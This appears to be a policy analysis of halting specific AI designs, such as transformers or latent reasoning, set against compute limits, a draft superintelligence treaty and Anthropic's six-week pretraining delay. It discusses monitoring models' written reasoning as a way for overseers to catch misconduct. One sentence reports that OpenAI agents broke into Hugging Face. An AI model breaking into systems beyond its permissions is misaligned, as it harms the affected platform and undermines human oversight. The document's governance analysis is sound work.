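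### Preparing for a successor or working on present systems

A change of paradigm could affect safety work much more than a change of architecture. Steven Byrnes expects a successor to large language models and works on the safety of AI that would learn somewhat like the human brain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he predicts that the successor would not rely on training data for its abilities and would need very little compute to reach human-level intelligence. Researchers could then test and improve it quickly, so he expects a sudden advance to superintelligence.

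If Byrnes is right, safety work that begins only after the new paradigm appears could come too late. Much current safety work would also transfer poorly to that paradigm. A system that had not learned from human writing would have no particular reason to use words as people do, so its written reasoning, if it had any, might be meaningless to a reader. Researchers could still run behavioural tests, but a fast-improving system could quickly outgrow them.

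The argument's weak point is its prediction that a new paradigm is coming. Byrnes argues that researchers tend to get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they take up an approach. He sees some support for this in the history of language models, though he doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. The analogy is also only evidence about how fast a new paradigm would improve once someone found it, not about whether one is coming.

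Researchers who work on present systems can test their methods on real models, and some methods are already useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Work aimed only at a successor will not help if systems like today's become dangerous before it arrives. The experts the UK AI Security Institute interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant, and that would be a much smaller change than the one Byrnes expects.

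A simple formula can illustrate the choice. Let p be the chance that the present design persists, and let t be the share of a project's value that carries over if it does not. The expected share of the value kept is

p + (1 − p) · t

With p = 0.5, a project with t = 0.8 keeps 0.9 of its value, and one with t = 0.2 keeps 0.6.

A safety project that transfers poorly to other designs can still be the better investment if the present design is likely enough to last. Suppose one project is worth 10 units under the present design and would keep 20% of that value under a different one (t = 0.2), while another is worth 7 units and would keep 90% (t = 0.9). If the probability p that the present design lasts is 0.5, their expected values are 6.0 and 6.65, so the second is slightly better. The first is better if p is above about 0.59.

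Work aimed only at a successor has no value if the present design persists, so the share of it expected to be useful is (1 − p) · q, where q is the share that fits the successor that arrives. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, this is 0.15. That can still justify some investment, especially if few people do such work or if there would be no time to start it later, two factors the formula omits.

The formula also leaves out benefits that come before a switch to a new paradigm. If a monitor prevents a serious accident in 2027, a switch in 2030 does not undo that.

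The right value of p also depends on the method. For a tool that reads attention weights, p is the chance that models keep attention where the tool needs it. For a monitor of written reasoning, p is the chance that models continue to do long reasoning in readable text. Replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones makes most of the attention tool useless but may hardly affect the monitor. Adding latent reasoning while keeping every attention layer could make most of the monitor useless but hardly affect the attention tool.

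## What a halt aimed at one approach would slow

Safety work tied to one design stays useful only as long as developers keep using that design. A halt could influence which design they use, or slow them down, by forbidding a design, a way of reasoning, a size of training run, a kind of research or a single project.

| Target | What it forbids | How others could detect a breach | Nearest permitted substitute | Likely delay |
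|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named architecture, such as full attention in every layer | Training such a model | Inspecting the code | A hybrid such as Kimi K3 | Up to a year to switch, then little |
| A property, such as latent reasoning | Long reasoning that the model never writes out | Inspecting the code | Written reasoning | Two to six weeks at present |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Larger runs | Tracking chips and inspecting data centres | Smaller runs with better methods | 6 to 24 years to match today's largest run |
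| Algorithmic research | Work on more efficient training | Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers | More compute with known methods | Each year of progress takes 1.2 to 1.7 years |
| One company's next training run | Starting before a set date | Outside evaluators inside the company | Research, post-training and rivals' runs | Two to three days for a six-week wait |

These are rough estimates. The first row assumes that the halt bans only models that use full attention in every layer. A ban on all attention would leave purely recurrent models, which recall exact text poorly, and nobody knows how long it would take to fix that.

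The second row uses the compute savings of roughly 7% to 18% that one study estimated for looped models. Developers who gave up an 18% saving would need 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as much compute. At the fivefold yearly growth in compute that Epoch AI estimates, they would reach that amount in about six weeks. But looping a few times is a mild form of latent reasoning. Full latent reasoning might save far more compute, in which case a halt would delay progress longer.

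The limit in the third row is one five-hundredth of the largest known training run. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit will match that largest run after 5.7 years (ln(500)/ln(3)). If efficiency grows 1.3 times a year, Byrnes's estimate for core learning algorithms, it will take about 24 years.

A research ban stops efficiency from growing but lets compute keep growing. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their product grows 15-fold. With efficiency frozen, developers need ln(15)/ln(5), or 1.7, years to make the progress that would otherwise take one year. With compute frozen and efficiency still growing, they need 2.5 years. If efficiency grows only 1.3-fold a year, they need 1.2 years with efficiency frozen and 7.1 with compute frozen, so freezing compute slows progress more at either rate. This calculation treats compute and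 efficiency as independent, which they probably are not.

### Writing "transformer" into a rule

Suppose that a law bans transformers. Kimi K3 has 24 attention layers and 69 recurrent ones, arranged in a layout that comes from the transformer. Whether the ban covers K3 depends on the wording:

| The rule covers models with | MiniMax M2 | Olmo 3 | Kimi K3 | Gated DeltaNet without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
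| Full attention in every layer | Yes | No | No | No |
| Softmax attention in more than half the layers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Softmax attention in any layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The transformer's block layout, with any mixer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first wording misses Olmo 3 because three-quarters of its layers use sliding-window attention, though the model is usually called a transformer. A developer could also avoid this wording by changing a single layer. The third wording covers K3, but also many image classifiers and the recurrent translation systems that used attention before 2017. The last covers most modern language models, including some that have no attention.

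A rule that banned "attention" without specifying "softmax attention" would be even less clear. Dao and Gu proved that some state-space models compute the same function as a form of linear attention, so the same model could be legal or illegal depending on which formula its developer used to describe it.

A rule about latent reasoning could limit the longest unwritten chain of operations instead of naming an architecture. That length can be measured for any design, and the published figures for open models that reason in writing are all below about 17,000. A limit of 20,000, for example, would allow all of those models but prohibit 1,000 latent steps in a row. It would also cover designs that keep attention in every layer but let unwritten reasoning grow with the text, which a rule about architecture would not.

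Inspectors would still need to see the design. When The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth, outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's own statements.

### How existing laws define their subject

The main laws on advanced AI avoid this problem by counting compute. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

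None of the three definitions mentions transformers, attention or recurrence. The AI Act comes closest to naming a method, but Article 3 mentions models trained on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which includes next-token prediction, only as an example of a general-purpose model. SB 53 describes a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and wide range of uses. A hybrid and a pure transformer trained with the same compute therefore have the same status under these thresholds.

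These laws impose duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but do not halt training at the thresholds. They also account for methods becoming more efficient. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold in response to algorithmic improvements, and SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

### A compute limit paired with limits on research

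The most detailed proposal for an actual halt also starts from compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The draft sets three limits:

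- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it prohibits training.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, it prohibits further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it requires approval and monitoring.

The top limit is low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit compute because developers can estimate it before training, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities that early. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its AI forecasts, does define its goal by ability. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing the frontier" to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear.

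To enforce the limits, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A forbidden run on a small hidden cluster would therefore be very slow.

For runs that need approval, the developer must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries then check on site that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The draft covers architectures, so training runs with a new sequence mixer would have to stay below 10²² FLOP until officials approved it. An approved list is much easier to write than a ban on transformers, because officials need to describe only the designs they allow, not every possible substitute.

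The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea". They give three reasons for it:

1. **Steady progress.** They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year.
2. **Sudden jumps.** The transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain by the estimate they use, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump could come with little warning.
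3. **Other paradigms.** A successor to deep learning might need so little compute that the limits would not matter.

The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials would look for violations by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. An unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would also be evidence of forbidden research.

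AIs that can do research have made this part harder to enforce. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they did not think existing AIs could contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. In 2026, the team of GPT-6 Astra agents searched for new linear-attention designs and trained only models far below the monitored range. 16 H100s running at full speed could train all of those models in under a day. Interviews with researchers would not reveal such a search if only a few people had started it. Inspectors would have to monitor what existing AIs were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder than detecting large training runs.

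### How a compute limit erodes

Under a fixed compute limit, developers can still train better models each year if training keeps becoming more efficient. Over five years, efficiency would rise 243-fold (3⁵) if it tripled each year, and 3.7-fold (1.3⁵) if it grew by a factor of 1.3 each year. The table applies these rates, and one in between, to the draft's top limit.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over five years | What 10²⁴ FLOP is then worth in today's terms | Limit that would keep models at today's level |
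|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1.9 | 25 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3 | 243 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |

After five years at the highest rate, a legal run would be equivalent to about half of today's largest run. A run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need 4.1 × 10²¹, well below the level at which monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could complete it in three days at full speed. At 1.3 times a year, the same run would stay in the monitored range for more than 17 years.

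The evidence doesn't settle which rate to expect. Scher and colleagues take the figure of three from Ho and colleagues' study of published models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and gets about 3.5 a year. Both figures come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. Byrnes's 1.3 is probably too low for this purpose, because it leaves out gains from better data, which would also weaken a limit over time.

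The middle rate comes from Forethought's estimate that efficiency doubles about every 13 months when training runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is a factor of about 1.9 a year. Patel and Han's gains from data and model recipes, measured on small models, multiply to about the same factor. However, Forethought's figure depends heavily on the transformer replacing the LSTM. Without another change that large, progress at fixed compute would be slower.

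Forethought concludes from this pattern that a compute limit would hold better than its designers thought. If most important methods bring large gains only in large training runs, a limit would keep developers from getting those gains, making a ban on research less necessary. Forethought cites the draft treaty as an example where this would weaken the argument for controlling research.

This conclusion is plausible for pretraining loss, but the evidence is weaker for other kinds of progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at scale, though no one has measured this cleanly. Davidson concludes that dependence on scale is probably only a small obstacle to AI improving its own software at an accelerating rate while compute stays fixed. If he is right, a compute limit could still quickly become less effective once AI does most of the research.

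### Letting compute grow while slowing algorithms

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, according to the post that announced the scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do.

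As Forethought describes the plan, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while efforts to slow algorithmic progress continue. This millionfold increase is about 4.6-fold a year over nine years, close to the recent rate of growth. The plan therefore relies much more on slowing algorithmic progress than on limiting the largest runs.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a system that would control AI research mainly through openness. Everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code, scaling curves and architecture designs, and outsiders could run the same experiments. If one country disliked a line of work, it could raise the matter with the others, and they might agree to ban it. Such a system could support a halt on a particular architecture, because every participant would know who was using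 it, but it would also show every developer the most efficient new designs.

Forethought also concludes that suppressing algorithms works less well as compute grows, because larger experiments make better methods easier to notice. Suppose a hidden design's advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM. By Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents, a millionfold increase in compute would multiply that advantage by about 48, so a design that halves the compute needed at 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce it 96-fold at 10³². Even a poor version of the design would then be much better than the established method.

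The exponents come from tiny models, so the figure of 96 is only an illustration. It also assumes that researchers try the design. Forethought calls the record of past gains "moderate evidence" that limiting algorithms without limiting compute would be ineffective. Openness might partly offset this problem, since participants could see a promising design early and agree not to use it, but a developer outside the deal would still have a growing reason to adopt it.

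### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a much narrower halt. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

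The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much a six-week pause would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median delay of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the pause, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is much shorter than the pause because other research and development continues.

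Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His description is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because a company can lose six weeks of its lead over competitors while the whole field loses only a few days.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving later models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) compares two waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland's figures for the pretraining delay also come from that project's modelling.

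| Halt | Modelled delay | What the delay applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks, once | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |

A two-week wait has a much larger effect than a six-week pause because it applies to every new model and slows the research that produces the next one. During each wait, though, researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly behind. All three figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, so the agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock is weak evidence that those assumptions are right.

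Anthropic's delay is a useful test of a narrow halt, but it does not show how replaceable an architecture is. During the pause, the company could not start that run with a transformer, a hybrid or any other design. It did not have to find a substitute and could use the same architecture in January. Testing an architectural halt would require banning one design while training continued with others, then comparing the results.

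The test is also incomplete because nobody has observed the effect that Lifland modelled. Outsiders can't easily tell how much work the delay displaced. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would probably expose a false claim this public.

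### Why a narrow halt might still be worth having

A halt can be worthwhile even if developers have a good substitute, because switching takes time. MiniMax's difficulties with precision and caching show that an unfamiliar design can slow even a capable team. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier argument that an extra "year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Forcing developers to change architectures might delay them by much of a year. But companies that already train hybrids would lose almost no time, and the delay for everyone else shrinks as the software improves.

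Steering developers towards safer designs is a better reason to halt one approach than slowing AI. If a halt on latent reasoning keeps models reasoning in text, investigators can continue to read that text for signs of misconduct, even if the halt doesn't slow AI at all. A close substitute for the halted approach even helps, because companies have less reason to resist a rule that delays them by a few weeks.

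Developers would give up little, which could also make agreement easier. The draft treaty requires governments to find the world's AI chips and move large clusters into monitored facilities within 120 days, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. A promise to avoid latent reasoning would involve far fewer organisations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's safety practices can spread because skilled candidates prefer employers that have them. He considers stopping AI altogether "infeasible and undesirable", so he might support a narrower step like this.

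Developers who agree to a halt still need to trust that the others are complying. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that a pause would need the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. A halt on latent reasoning would need the same, because a company could use the technique secretly in its own laboratory, where no customer would see the model's outputs.

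### Where developers would go instead

The main objection to banning an architecture is that developers can switch to another. A developer barred from using full attention in every layer can train a hybrid with similar or lower loss, and after the switch may progress no more slowly than before. The ban would then have used up political effort that could have gone into a limit on compute, which would affect every design.

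A ban could also push developers towards designs that researchers understand less well. Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty covering only machine learning might encourage people to develop new paradigms outside its definitions. If such a paradigm needed few AI chips, governments would also lose their best way of detecting violations.

A rule that banned all attention, and therefore the transformer, could encourage the long hidden reasoning that a halt on latent reasoning would try to prevent. Developers would have to rely on recurrent state, for which interpretability tools are less mature. They might also return to nonlinear recurrence because it is better at tracking changes. In networks of that kind, like the original LSTM, the chain of unwritten steps grows with the length of the text.

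A halt on latent reasoning carries less of this risk because it leaves the best-studied designs legal, but it could still fail if some countries stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A country that gave up only latent reasoning would lose ground more slowly, and how slowly would depend on how much the technique turns out to save.
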